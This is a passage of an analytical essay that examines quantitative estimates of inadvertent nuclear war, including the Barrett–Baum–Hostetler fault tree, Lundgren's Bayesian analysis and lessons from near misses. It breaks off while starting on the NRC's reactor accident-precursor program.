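The model is meant to estimate the top event of its fault tree, a launch in response to a false alarm. This can happen in a calm period OR in a crisis. In a calm period, it requires a serious alarm (one that reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference) AND promotion of that alarm to the highest level AND a leader's decision to launch. In a crisis, it requires the same three steps, but a low-level alarm can also count as serious if officers cannot explain it before the decision time runs out.

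To turn the tree into a number, Barrett and colleagues treat alarms as a Poisson process. Each OR adds the rates of the events below it, and each AND multiplies a rate by the probability of the next step. Without a separate branch for terrorism, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is roughly

$$\lambda = S\,q_1 r_1 + f\,(S+U)\,q_2 r_2.$$

$S$ is the number of serious alarms a year in the two countries together, and $f$ is the fraction of time they spend in crisis. $U$ is the number of low-level alarms that would outlast the decision time if a crisis lasted all year. The $q$'s are the chances that an alarm is promoted, and the $r$'s are the chances that a leader then launches. In each pair, the first value applies in calm periods and the second in crises. The annual probability is $1-e^{-\lambda}$.

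The chance that a low-level alarm is still unexplained after a decision time of $w$ minutes is $e^{-w/y}$, where $y$ is the average number of minutes officers need to explain one. If $y$ is 3.5, about 1 percent of alarms that appear to show land-based missiles heading for Russia are still unexplained after the decision time of 16 minutes. For alarms that appear to show submarine missiles, the decision time is 20 seconds, and 91 percent are still unexplained when it ends.

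| Input | Values in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms per country | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255 a year, equally likely | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms per country | none in four years out of seven, two in the other three | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's 2008 article |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
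| Average time to explain a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |

The low-level counts are far below the 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year that Podvig describes, apparently because they include only conferences about a possible threat. Both crisis lengths are based on the Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days to settle, though American forces stayed on raised alert for 30.

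The 6 percent upper limit for crises is harder to defend. It comes from Hellman's three initiating events in fifty years, but by his own account only one of those became a major crisis. Including this upper limit raises the average chance of a crisis from 2 percent a year to 2.7 percent.

### Steps that nobody has ever taken

No American alarm has ever reached a Missile Attack Conference, and no leader has launched on a false alarm, so the chances of promotion and launch have no measured frequency. The clean record enters the model here. If a step could have happened $n$ times and never did, Barrett and colleagues give its probability $p$ the distribution

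$$f(p) = (n+1)(1-p)^n.$$

This is the posterior that Laplace's rule gives for years without use, with alarms in place of years, and its mean is again $1/(n+2)$. With no trials, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the mean is one half. After one trial without the event, the density is $2(1-p)$ and the mean is one third. After 63 such trials, the mean is 1/65.

For launches in calm periods, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler count one trial, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They treat it as an alarm that reached the Russian president, who chose not to launch. They find no applicable case for launches in a crisis, so the chance that a leader launches can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. For promotion, $n$ is the number of serious alarms that the model implies have occurred since about 1975, when they believe the present warning systems and procedures came into use.

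A computer then draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the annual probability, and repeats this 10,000 times to produce a distribution of estimates.

### The results

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler ran the model under two assumptions. In the "Danger Calm" case, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the "Safe Calm" case, they would believe one only during a crisis, so the first term of the formula is zero.

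| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

The means are well above the medians because most draws give a low risk and a few give a very high one. The upper end of the first range is 350 times the lower end, so quoting the model's result as "2 percent a year" hides how uncertain the estimate is.

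The June 2013 preprint has a note saying that the published article "differs significantly" from it, but the two differ mainly in arrangement. The journal moved the appendix, which contains many of the inputs, online. Its Russian translation of the published article has the same main inputs and results as the preprint.

Replacing the model's distributions with their averages gives results close to the published means. The two countries together average 1.7 serious alarms a year, or about 63 in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If nobody promoted any of them to the highest level, the average chance of promotion is 1/65, or one promotion every 38 years. One third of those would lead to a launch, so the chance of a launch during calm periods is about 0.9 percent a year.

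For the crisis branch, the averages imply a crisis in 2.7 percent of years, lasting three weeks. The two countries would have about 17 low-level alarms during a crisis, and six of them would outlast the decision time if alarms are equally likely to indicate land-based and submarine attacks. Averaged over all years, that is 0.15 unexplained crisis alarms a year, or between five and six since 1975. On average, about 13 percent of these would be promoted, and half of the promoted alarms would lead to a launch. This adds 1 percent a year, bringing the model's total to 1.9 percent.

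The five or six crisis alarms in this calculation are an expected number rather than an observed one. No crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis happened between 1975 and 2012, so if the full model handles this step in the same way, it counts some hypothetical restraint by officers in crises.

Dividing the 1 percent annual risk from crises by the 2.7 percent annual chance of a crisis gives nearly 40 percent. The model therefore implies that, on average, more than a third of crises would end in a launch caused by a false alarm, not counting deliberate escalation. This is within the 10 to 50 percent that Hellman chose for the chance of nuclear use in a crisis, but it has a weaker basis, since it depends largely on the assumption, made for lack of any evidence, that a leader is as likely to launch as not.

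The model has another branch in which terrorists explode a nuclear weapon and one country mistakes the explosion for an attack by the other. It starts from a survey of security experts by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which the most common estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 5 percent. This branch adds little to the total risk. In the Danger Calm case, terrorist attacks reach the highest level at a median rate of 0.06 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for ordinary false alarms. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not deliberately choose a moment of crisis, but they warn that some might.

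### Why fewer false alarms help so little

A reader could object that the alarm counts come from a few bad years and that modern equipment may produce far fewer alarms. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tested this by scaling down the alarm rates for the whole period since 1975. The estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the alarm rates, and the effect was weaker in the Danger Calm case.

The reason is the distribution for steps that have never happened. Every serious alarm is an opportunity for disaster, but every one that ended quietly is also evidence that officers do not promote false alarms. With fewer alarms in the record there are fewer opportunities, but also less evidence of restraint, so the estimated chance of promotion rises. If $x$ is the yearly number of serious alarms and $T$ the number of years, the rate of promoted alarms is

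$$\frac{x}{xT+2}.$$

When $xT$ is much larger than 2, this is close to $1/T$ and the number of alarms cancels out, much as the number of provocations cancels out of Hellman's 2008 calculation. The simplified version gives these yearly risks:

| Alarms since 1975, compared with the 1977–1983 rates | From calm periods | From crises |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.87% | 1.0% |
| Half as many | 0.85% | 0.8% |
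| One tenth as many | 0.69% | 0.3% |

The calm-period estimate depends very little on the alarm data. It is roughly one promotion in 37 years multiplied by a one-third chance of launch, and both figures come mainly from the prior and the length of the record. The detailed fault tree makes the estimate look better supported than it is.

Reducing false alarms would still lower the risk. The table applies only if alarms were always rarer than the model assumes. If alarms were frequent in the past and become half as frequent from now on, the evidence of restraint remains, the chance of promotion stays at 1/65, and the risk from serious alarms in calm periods falls by half.

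### Moving submarines and lowering alert

Barrett and colleagues trust their comparisons between policies more than their estimates of absolute risk. They examined two proposals. One is to keep missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other, from Pavel Podvig, is for each country to take its missiles off alert part of the time without letting the other know when.

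| Median annual probability | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move them | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines helps because it gives officers time to explain an alarm. In the Safe Calm case, the median risk falls to a tenth if both countries do it. The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that an unexplained low-level alarm in a crisis counts as a serious one. If officers would wait for a second sensor, moving the submarines would reduce the risk much less.

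The benefit of lowering the alert follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while forces are off alert. Two countries that are each off alert half the time therefore have half the risk.

Both measures could create other dangers. A country might promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a surprise attack, or learn to detect when the other side's missiles were off alert. In a plain-language summary, Barrett and colleagues say they would need to study the effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before recommending either measure.

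### Old data and missing decisions

The most recent alarm count in the model is now 43 years old. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the lack of later reports does not mean that alarms stopped. The old numbers are also hard to interpret. They rose during the period, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. She objects to calling every such conference a false alarm, because many were about real test launches, and officers resolved them through routine procedures.

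There are no comparable figures for Soviet and Russian alarms, so the model assumes that Russia has similar sensors and procedures to the United States and the same alarm rates. Barrett and colleagues admit that the real values could differ significantly, but they had no public data for correcting the assumed ones.

The most serious gap is in the evidence for the chance that a leader would launch, since half the calculation in calm periods and more in crises depends on it. The only trial is the Norwegian rocket, and even that may not count. In a note to *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, Barrett writes that the available history does not clearly show that top Russian leaders ever mistook the rocket for a submarine missile.

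Correcting this would raise the estimate. Removing the rocket leaves no trial in which a leader declined to launch, so the average chance of a launch rises from one third to one half, and the simplified calm-period risk rises from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. If the rocket did reach the highest level, the model should count it as a promotion as well as a case of a leader declining to launch. That would roughly double the chance of promotion and bring the risk to 1.7 percent.

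These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about what a president would do. A uniform distribution makes it as likely that leaders would launch on 90 to 100 percent of convincing false alarms as on 0 to 10 percent. Someone who thinks leaders would nearly always wait could reasonably put the chance of launching on such an alarm at 1 percent in both calm periods and crises, which the alarm data do not rule out. The simplified total would then fall from 1.9 percent a year to about 0.05 percent.

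Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis and the probabilities for which they used a uniform distribution. They add that the total may still be too low, because the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise giving more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific outputs.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler check their result in two ways, but both checks are weak. First, 37 years without an inadvertent war rules out average risks above 8 percent a year at the usual 95 percent level, and their means are well below that. They concede that many readers will find 8 percent too high to be a useful test. Second, their median of 0.9 percent is close to Hellman's 1 percent. But they took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the two estimates are not independent. His figure also covers nuclear war from all causes,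 so it should be higher than an estimate for false alarms alone.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A different criticism concerns the method. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson 2019), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the usual techniques of safety analysis are 50 to 75 years old and assume that accidents come from component failures. In complex systems, accidents also happen when every component works as specified.

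Her clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. Its landing legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the legs and the software would have missed the accident, because neither failed.

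Leveson developed another method, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances and then look for ways the system could issue them. The US Missile Defense Agency used it in 2005 to look for ways its missile interceptors could launch by mistake. The analysts describe a fictional version of that system in which an operator turns off all the rules for deleting old targets. If someone then enters a release command by mistake, the software signals the launch station to prepare to fire, although there is no threat.

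Her objection applies to methods based on component failure in general, but it affects the 2013 model less than it would a fault tree of chips and cables, because the model's alarm counts include false alarms from any cause, including unforeseen interactions. A false alarm caused by a technician's training tape counts the same as one caused by a faulty chip.

The objection is stronger higher up the tree, where the model multiplies the chances of an alarm, a promotion and a launch. Multiplying average chances works only if the circumstances that produce an alarm do not also make the later steps more likely. But the same network fault could produce the alarm and cut off the officers who might correct it. An American alert could also cause a Soviet one, and American sensors would then detect real Soviet preparations. The model captures part of this by separating calm periods from crises, but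 it treats crises as independent of how either side responds to an alarm. Leveson also doubts that human and software errors are random in the sense that a probability requires.

Barrett and colleagues had conceded part of this six years earlier. They wrote that the interactions in nuclear weapons systems may be impossible to predict fully, and that a complete analysis would need far more information than is public. Leveson's method is probably better for finding dangerous combinations and designing systems to prevent them. But it does not produce a yearly probability, so it cannot replace the model for anyone who wants to compare the risk of nuclear war with other risks.

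### Other routes, and what has changed since 2013

Barrett's RAND paper adds two routes to the earlier fault tree but gives no probabilities. In the first, a conventional war near Russia escalates when NATO crosses a nuclear threshold without knowing it. For example, NATO aircraft might attack command posts to protect nearby troops, and Russian leaders might believe the aim is to disable their nuclear forces. Russia might respond with a battlefield nuclear weapon, and a larger exchange could follow.

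The second route involves Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders are dead. Analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union deployed. In the version Barrett describes, leaders switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detect a nuclear explosion and it loses contact with the leadership, an officer in a bunker can launch. A terrorist bomb near Moscow might produce both signals, and a meteor might too if communications failed at the same time. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a thousand tons of TNT, but hardly any explode near Moscow.

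Perimeter might also reduce the danger from false alarms, since leaders who trust it have less reason to launch before an attack has landed. An estimate that covered only Perimeter's own false alarms would leave out this benefit.

Barrett thought in 2016 that the risk might be rising. Russia had eight or nine early-warning satellites in high elliptical orbits from 1987 to 1996, plus one in a fixed position above the equator. It had none in operation from 2014 until November 2015, when it launched the first of a new series. In the model, losing the satellites could reduce the number of alarms, since there would be no satellite alarms caused by sunlight. But it could also make each remaining alarm harder to explain, because officers who saw something odd on radar would have no satellite data to reassure them. Barrett expected the overall effect to be harmful.

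Alert levels had changed less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) reported that the United States and Russia still kept hundreds of nuclear weapons ready for rapid launch, more than two decades after the Cold War. A leader in either country could therefore still launch within minutes of a warning, a condition the 2013 model depends on.

The war in Ukraine is a difficult case for the model, whose crises last at most 30 days. With the average inputs above, a full year of crisis would bring 97 alarms that officers could not explain in time, and about six launches. No launch has occurred since Russia's invasion in February 2022. The war may not count as a crisis in the model's sense, which is roughly a period when nuclear forces are on much higher alert. If it does count, the model's chances of promotion and launch in a crisis must be far too high.

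## Combining near misses with the fact that no war followed

In the 2013 model, every alarm that officers dismissed counts both as a chance of disaster and as evidence that officers dismiss false alarms. Any list of near misses is ambiguous in the same way, because someone who learns of another one could conclude either that the world is more dangerous than it seemed or that its safeguards work.

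Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, compiled one of the best-known lists of near misses. His *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* describes mostly American incidents from 1956 to 1995. Phillips has no doubt that the Soviet Union had as many, which would make forty. If each carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all forty was $0.99^{40}$, or 67 percent. If each carried a 10 percent chance, the chance of avoiding war was 1.5 percent.

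Phillips uses this kind of arithmetic to show how small risks add up, and says that he is not trying to calculate an actual probability. But the same arithmetic can also be used to infer the risk per mishap from the fact that no war followed. Surviving forty mishaps is about 45 times as likely if each carried a 1 percent risk of war as if each carried a 10 percent risk, so someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should end up 98 percent sure of the lower one. Survival is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower figures. At 0.1 percent each, the chance of surviving all forty is 96 percent, only 1.4 times the chance at 1 percent.

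### What one more alarm adds

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. It is an illustration, not a published estimate, and it extends the earlier reasoning about promoted alarms to the whole path from an alarm to a war. Suppose alarms come at a rate of $\lambda$ a year for $T$ years, all end safely, and each has the same unknown chance of leading to nuclear war. With a uniform prior on that escalation probability, Laplace's rule puts its average at $1/(\lambda T+2)$ after $\lambda T$ safe endings. Multiplying by the number of alarms a year gives a mean yearly rate of

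$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda T+2}.$$

The table gives the result for 81 years, and results for the confident Beta(1, 99) prior and the less certain Beta(0.1, 9.9) used earlier. Here both priors have an average escalation probability of 1 percent per alarm.

| Alarms | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 81 years | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One a decade | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
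| One a year | 1.2% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| Ten a year | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.12% |

Under the uniform prior, the estimate never exceeds $1/T$, or 1.2 percent a year, however many alarms there were. In this model, learning of another survived near miss always raises the estimate, but by less each time, so finding hundreds of forgotten alarms in an archive would hardly change it. Someone who already knew how often alarms occur would learn only that this one ended safely, and would lower their estimate.

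The uniform prior gives the first alarm a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. That is a strange assumption for many of Phillips's incidents. In one, observers reported a flight of swans as unidentified aircraft over Turkey. The ceiling of 1.2 percent comes from the one imaginary war built into this prior. With the last prior in the table, the ceiling is a tenth as high. The model also treats all alarms as equally dangerous and leaves out wars that begin without an alarm.

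### Where the alarm stopped

Once the number of alarms stops mattering, most of the remaining information is in how each alarm ended. Suppose three independent barriers stand between an alarm and a launch, and each has an unknown chance of failing, again with a uniform prior. Before any alarms occur, the chance that one would get through all three barriers is 12.5 percent. After one alarm ends safely, the average chance of failure is two thirds for a barrier that failed, one third for a barrier that held, and still one half for a barrier the alarm never reached.

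| Barrier that stopped the alarm | Chance that the next alarm gets through all three |
|---|---|
| First | 8.3% |
| Second | 11.1% |
| Third | 14.8% |

A near miss can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk of war, depending on how far it went. A serious one raises the estimate by a larger factor for people who trusted the barriers. With a Beta(1, 99) prior for each barrier, an alarm that got past the first would nearly double their estimate, and one that only the last barrier stopped would nearly quadruple it. Someone with Waltz's confidence in deterrence should be more surprised by a serious near miss than Sagan would be, and should change their mind more.

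Hellman gives the example of the Concorde, which had never crashed before July 2000. The fatal accident that month had four steps: a tire burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The first two steps had already happened repeatedly. Concorde tires had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft, and Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have grounded the fleet. For nuclear war, there is no comparable set of past cases from which to estimate the probability of the steps that haven't happened.

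Some people instead borrow the ratio of near misses to accidents from industry. Sandman (2015), in *Warning, or False Alarm*, a column for safety professionals, suggests that people see a near miss as a warning if they know that the behavior often causes accidents, and as evidence of low risk if they don't know this. Knowing the ratio would show which reading is right. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online forum post, takes a ratio of 100 to one from industrial studies, assumes about one near miss a year for global catastrophes of all kinds, and concludes that a catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

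The same post cites ratios as high as 3,000 to one. A commenter calculates that one near miss for each year of cold war, at 100 to one, implies a 63 percent chance of nuclear winter per century, while one near miss per decade, at 3,000 to one, implies 0.21 percent. The ratio also depends on what each industry counts as a near miss. Phillips's list includes an incident in which a bear climbed a fence in Minnesota and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring error in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Factory statistics therefore don't help much in estimating how many such incidents it takes to start a war.

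### Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, does a fuller Bayesian analysis of crises and mishaps. For crises, he starts with the odds that two participants gave for the Cuban missile crisis. He averages the middle of Kennedy's range, 41.7 percent, with Bundy's 1 percent to get a 21.3 percent chance of nuclear war. He then assumes that nuclear war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. These assumptions imply a 42.7 percent chance of a provocation.

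Lundgren gives this prior about as much weight as 1.2 observed crises. The Cuban crisis passed without a major provocation, which lowers the estimated chance of such a provocation to 23 percent and the chance of nuclear war to 11.5 percent. He assumes that the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba. Because they also ended safely, the chance of nuclear war falls to 7.5 percent for Cuba and 7.5 percent for the other crises combined, or 14.3 percent overall.

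The first drop is large because the prior has little weight. If the prior had ten times as much, the same safe ending would lower the estimate from 21.3 percent only to about 20 percent. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, uses a much firmer prior for the Cuban missile crisis and the 1983 Soviet false alarm, with an average escalation probability of 44 percent and most of the probability between 30 and 60 percent. Graves does not update this prior for both events ending safely, but doing so would lower the average only to 40 percent.

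Lundgren's update may also count survival twice. Hellman writes that Kennedy gave his odds after the crisis, and Bundy still called the risk small in a 1988 book. If their estimates already took the peaceful outcome into account, it is a mistake to lower them again because of it. Lundgren also tries treating the crisis as a series of minor provocations that did happen, such as the blockade and the shooting down of the U-2. This raises the risk from two such crises from 14.3 percent to 19.7 percent.

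For mishaps, he estimates the chance that leaders would mistake an incident for an attack, and then the chance that this mistake would lead to nuclear war. He measures the first chance in units of relative risk. An ordinary mishap during a crisis counts as one unit, an ordinary mishap in calm times as half a unit, and a false warning of missiles as five, because leaders would have at most fifteen minutes to check it. Forty mishaps during crises, forty in calm times and eight false warnings add up to 100 units. Both counts of forty are his own estimates and include unreported Soviet incidents.

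His prior is a 10 percent chance that each unit is mistaken for an attack, with the weight of five observations. He counts one mistake in the 100 units, Petrov's alarm, which lowers the chance to $1.5/105$, or 1.4 percent. The next table shows his estimates of the chance of war if leaders had believed each false warning. The last column multiplies these estimates by the chance of such a mistake, which is about 7 percent for five units.

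| Incident | Chance of war if believed | Implied chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Training tape, 1979 | 76% | 5% |
| Computer chip, 3 June 1980 | 51% | 4% |
| Computer chip, 6 June 1980 | 30% | 2% |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | 30% | 2% |
| Able Archer, 1983 (counted as three warnings) | 76% each | 15% |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 13% | 1% |

Leaving out the Norwegian rocket, which came after the Cold War, he puts the chance of nuclear war from mishaps at 34.9 percent. Including the crises raises his estimate to 44.3 percent for the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3 percent a year.

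The 15 percent for Able Archer is hard to reconcile with the East European archives, which suggest that Soviet leaders were not expecting an attack. But removing the exercise from the calculation lowers Lundgren's mishap estimate only from 34.9 to 33.2 percent. The calculation then has fewer chances for war, but also 15 fewer units without a mistake, which raises the estimated risk from every other mishap.

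### Launch on warning, and the years after 1989

The 44.3 percent is based on the crises and mishaps that happened. Lundgren's second estimate allows for the chance that there could have been more or fewer of them, and adds the risk of a conventional war between the great powers turning nuclear. These changes raise the total to 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

He bases the conventional route on the history of great-power wars before 1945. He expects that, without nuclear weapons, such a war would begin in 2.5 percent of peaceful years. He then uses the years of peace since 1945 to update his estimate of the proportion of these wars that nuclear deterrence prevents. The estimate rises from 50 to 64.8 percent, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 99.94 percent. He also assumes that 65 percent of great-power wars would become nuclear. The result is a 19.2 percent chance of nuclear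 war by this route in 66 years.

The timing of crises matters too. Lundgren assumes that from 1976 both sides were under pressure to launch before incoming missiles could land. He estimates that a crisis like Cuba had a 14.1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war before that change and a 36.9 percent chance after it. No such crisis occurred between 1976 and 1989, so the first estimate leaves out a danger that the world avoided partly by luck.

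Lundgren's figure of 1.3 percent a year is an average for the Cold War, so using it for 2026 requires a separate argument that the danger is similar. He gives no separate estimate for the period since the Cold War. For the years after 1989, he assumes no risk of a general conventional war and rates only one incident, the Norwegian rocket. He does calculate the risk of nuclear war if the Cold War had lasted another 22 years. Even if both sides had learned to eliminate the danger of false missile warnings in calm periods, he puts the risk over those extra years at 44 percent, mainly because a crisis could have come while forces were ready to launch on warning.

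Lundgren's sensitivity tests give a wide range. Halving or doubling all seven main assumptions of the first estimate at once, whichever lowers the risk in each case, gives a risk of 7.3 percent for the Cold War, or about 0.2 percent a year. Changing them all the other way gives 91.2 percent, or about 5.4 percent a year. Lundgren argues that such ranges don't entitle people to pick the number they like, and that the mean remains the best estimate. He is right about the first point, but the mean is only as reliable as the weights behind it, most of which are his own judgments.

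### Whether Petrov was a failure or a safeguard

Lundgren's result depends more on how he classifies Petrov's alarm than on any other single judgment. Without that incident, the chance of a mistake falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent per unit, and the mishap estimate falls from 34.9 to 14.6 percent. The combined risk would then be about 27 percent for the Cold War, or 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.3.

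Lundgren counts the Petrov incident as a mistake by the Soviet command, which had put error-prone technology and procedures in place. Petrov then reported the alarm as false, against protocol and without hard evidence. On this reading, the system failed and Petrov's disobedience made up for it. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) supports this reading with the remark that a computer in his position would have followed protocol.

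But this does not fit Lundgren's own definition of the trigger for war, which is a mistake that goes uncorrected until leaders decide whether to retaliate. Petrov corrected this one well before then. The satellite's error is already in the model, because it is why the incident counts as a mishap. Treating it also as a mistaken belief by the command counts it twice. If Petrov's alarm counts as a survived mishap like the others, the chance of a mistake is $0.5/105$ per unit, almost the same as when the incident is left out.

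Counting the night as a complete success would be too reassuring, though, because another officer might have confirmed the warning. In the three-barrier model, the satellite system failed, the duty officer stopped the false alarm, and the higher commanders were never tested. With a uniform prior and one success, the chance that the next duty officer would confirm a similar alarm is one in three, which makes this barrier a poor safeguard. But the overall risk was still below 1 percent if the General Staff had only a one in twenty chance of believing the warning without support from radar, and would then have launched half the time. Those last two figures are invented, and historians would need to estimate the real ones.

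Petrov's alarm should raise the estimated risk from Soviet satellites and perhaps from duty officers, but it is weak evidence about the final steps toward war. Lundgren's lower figure of 14.6 percent seems closer to what his definition supports, though it still counts Able Archer as three separate warnings.

### Shared causes

Multiplying forty survival chances assumes that the mishaps were independent, but eleven of Phillips's twenty belong to the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the Soviet side also had eleven, and that all 22 would have had the same outcome, so they count as one trial. That leaves 19 independent trials instead of forty. If each carried a 10 percent risk of war, the chance of surviving all of them is 14 percent instead of 1.5 percent. The absence of war is then only six times as likely at a 1 percent risk as at a 10 percent risk, instead of 45 times.

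In the uniform-prior model, this correction doubles the average escalation probability from $1/42$ to $1/21$ per trial. The yearly rate hardly changes, because there are also about half as many trials. The correction changes a forecast for the next crisis much more than it changes the long-run average.

Crises make this problem worse because high tension makes some kinds of false alarm more likely and leaders more likely to act on them, as Baum and colleagues point out. A hundred alarms that officers dismissed in calm years are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat one in a crisis. Pooling alarms from both periods gives an escalation probability that is too low for crises and too high for calm years.

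Barriers can also fail from a shared cause. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost all contact with NORAD and with three missile-warning radar stations. The links had backups that were supposed to be independent, so officers had to consider an enemy attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Every line ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A bomber already flying near Greenland radioed one of the radar stations and reported that there was no attack. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single fault disables all three one time in a hundred, the risk is at least ten times as high.

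### Repairs

A near miss can also prompt repairs that make another less likely. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, the United States built a separate facility so that staff would no longer run test tapes on a computer that might be in operational use. A forecast should give that cause of alarms less weight than it had in the past, because ignoring such repairs overstates future risk.

But repairs can come too late or leave a related fault in place. In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 strayed to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. The Air Force decided to move the route, but it had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock during the Cuban crisis. On 26 October, an unannounced American missile test worried the radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, and commanders ordered that radar sites get advance notice of tests. Two days later, the same station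 reported a missile heading for Florida. Its operators had confused a satellite with a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. Nobody had told them about the satellite because the office responsible was busy with other crisis work.

The order had fixed the problem of unannounced tests, but it did not cover simulated attacks run on working equipment. Seventeen years later, a tape of a simulated attack caused the NORAD alarm.

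## How well near misses have predicted reactor accidents

No nuclear war has happened since both sides could retaliate, so nobody can check an estimate based on near misses against actual wars. Civil nuclear power allows such a check, because American engineers have been assigning probabilities to reactor near misses since 1979 and their record of incidents includes one real accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Accident Sequence Precursor program since the summer of 1979, a few months after about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An accident precursor is an incident that could have led to core damage if a few more things had gone wrong. Core damage happens when cooling fails and the fuel overheats.

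### From an incident report to a probability

The law requires operators of American plants to report failures of safety equipment and other serious irregularities. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory screens these reports for events such as emergency shutdowns with complications, losses of outside power and leaks of coolant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 reports for 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24.

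The analysts put the failures that occurred into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If equipment was out of order but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the outage raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An incident generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

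*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984) works through a real case in which a plant's turbine and generator shut down and the transformer that should have brought in power from the grid was disconnected. The reactor then depended on emergency generators and on auxiliary feedwater pumps, which help carry heat away from the core.

| Step | Chance |
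|---|---|
| Nobody restores outside power in time | 34% |
| Emergency power fails | 0.036% |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails, with emergency power working | 0.027% |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails, without emergency power | 12% |
| High-pressure injection cannot replace the feedwater | 100% |

In the most likely path to core damage, outside power stays off and the feedwater pumps fail. The chance of this is $0.34\times0.00027$, or 9.2 in 100,000. The path through a failure of emergency power adds $0.34\times0.00036\times0.12$, or 1.5 in 100,000. The other paths add almost nothing, so the total chance of core damage is about one in 9,400.

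The last row of the table is 100 percent because plants then had no procedure for cooling the core with the high-pressure injection pumps if the feedwater failed. A procedure that worked 88 percent of the time would have reduced the total to about one in 38,000. So even if the exact probabilities are wrong, the calculation suggests that adding such a procedure would have been useful.

Most of the inputs come from experience. For the feedwater pumps, Cottrell and colleagues found eight failures in 288 reactor-years. They used engineering judgment to weight each failure by the chance that operators could not have fixed it in time, which gave the equivalent of 2.14 complete failures. Dividing by an estimated 7,862 tests and other demands gives a failure rate of 0.027 percent per demand.

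To get an accident rate, analysts add up the conditional probabilities $P_i$ of the precursors and divide by the number of reactor-years $T$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum P_i}{T}.$$

They include only incidents that actually challenged the safety systems. They also add an allowance for losses of main feedwater, which plants did not usually have to report.

### The first estimate and its critics

For the program's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) selected 529 of about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 for detailed review. They found 169 precursors, 52 of which had a conditional probability of at least one in a thousand of leading to severe core damage. They estimated the rate of such damage at 0.17 to 0.45 percent per reactor-year, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years.

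This estimate was much higher than most earlier ones, and the industry objected. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) concluded that it was about thirty times too high. Minogue (1983) compares the two calculations in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo on the dispute. The table converts his figures into the number of core-damage accidents expected in the study's 432 reactor-years.

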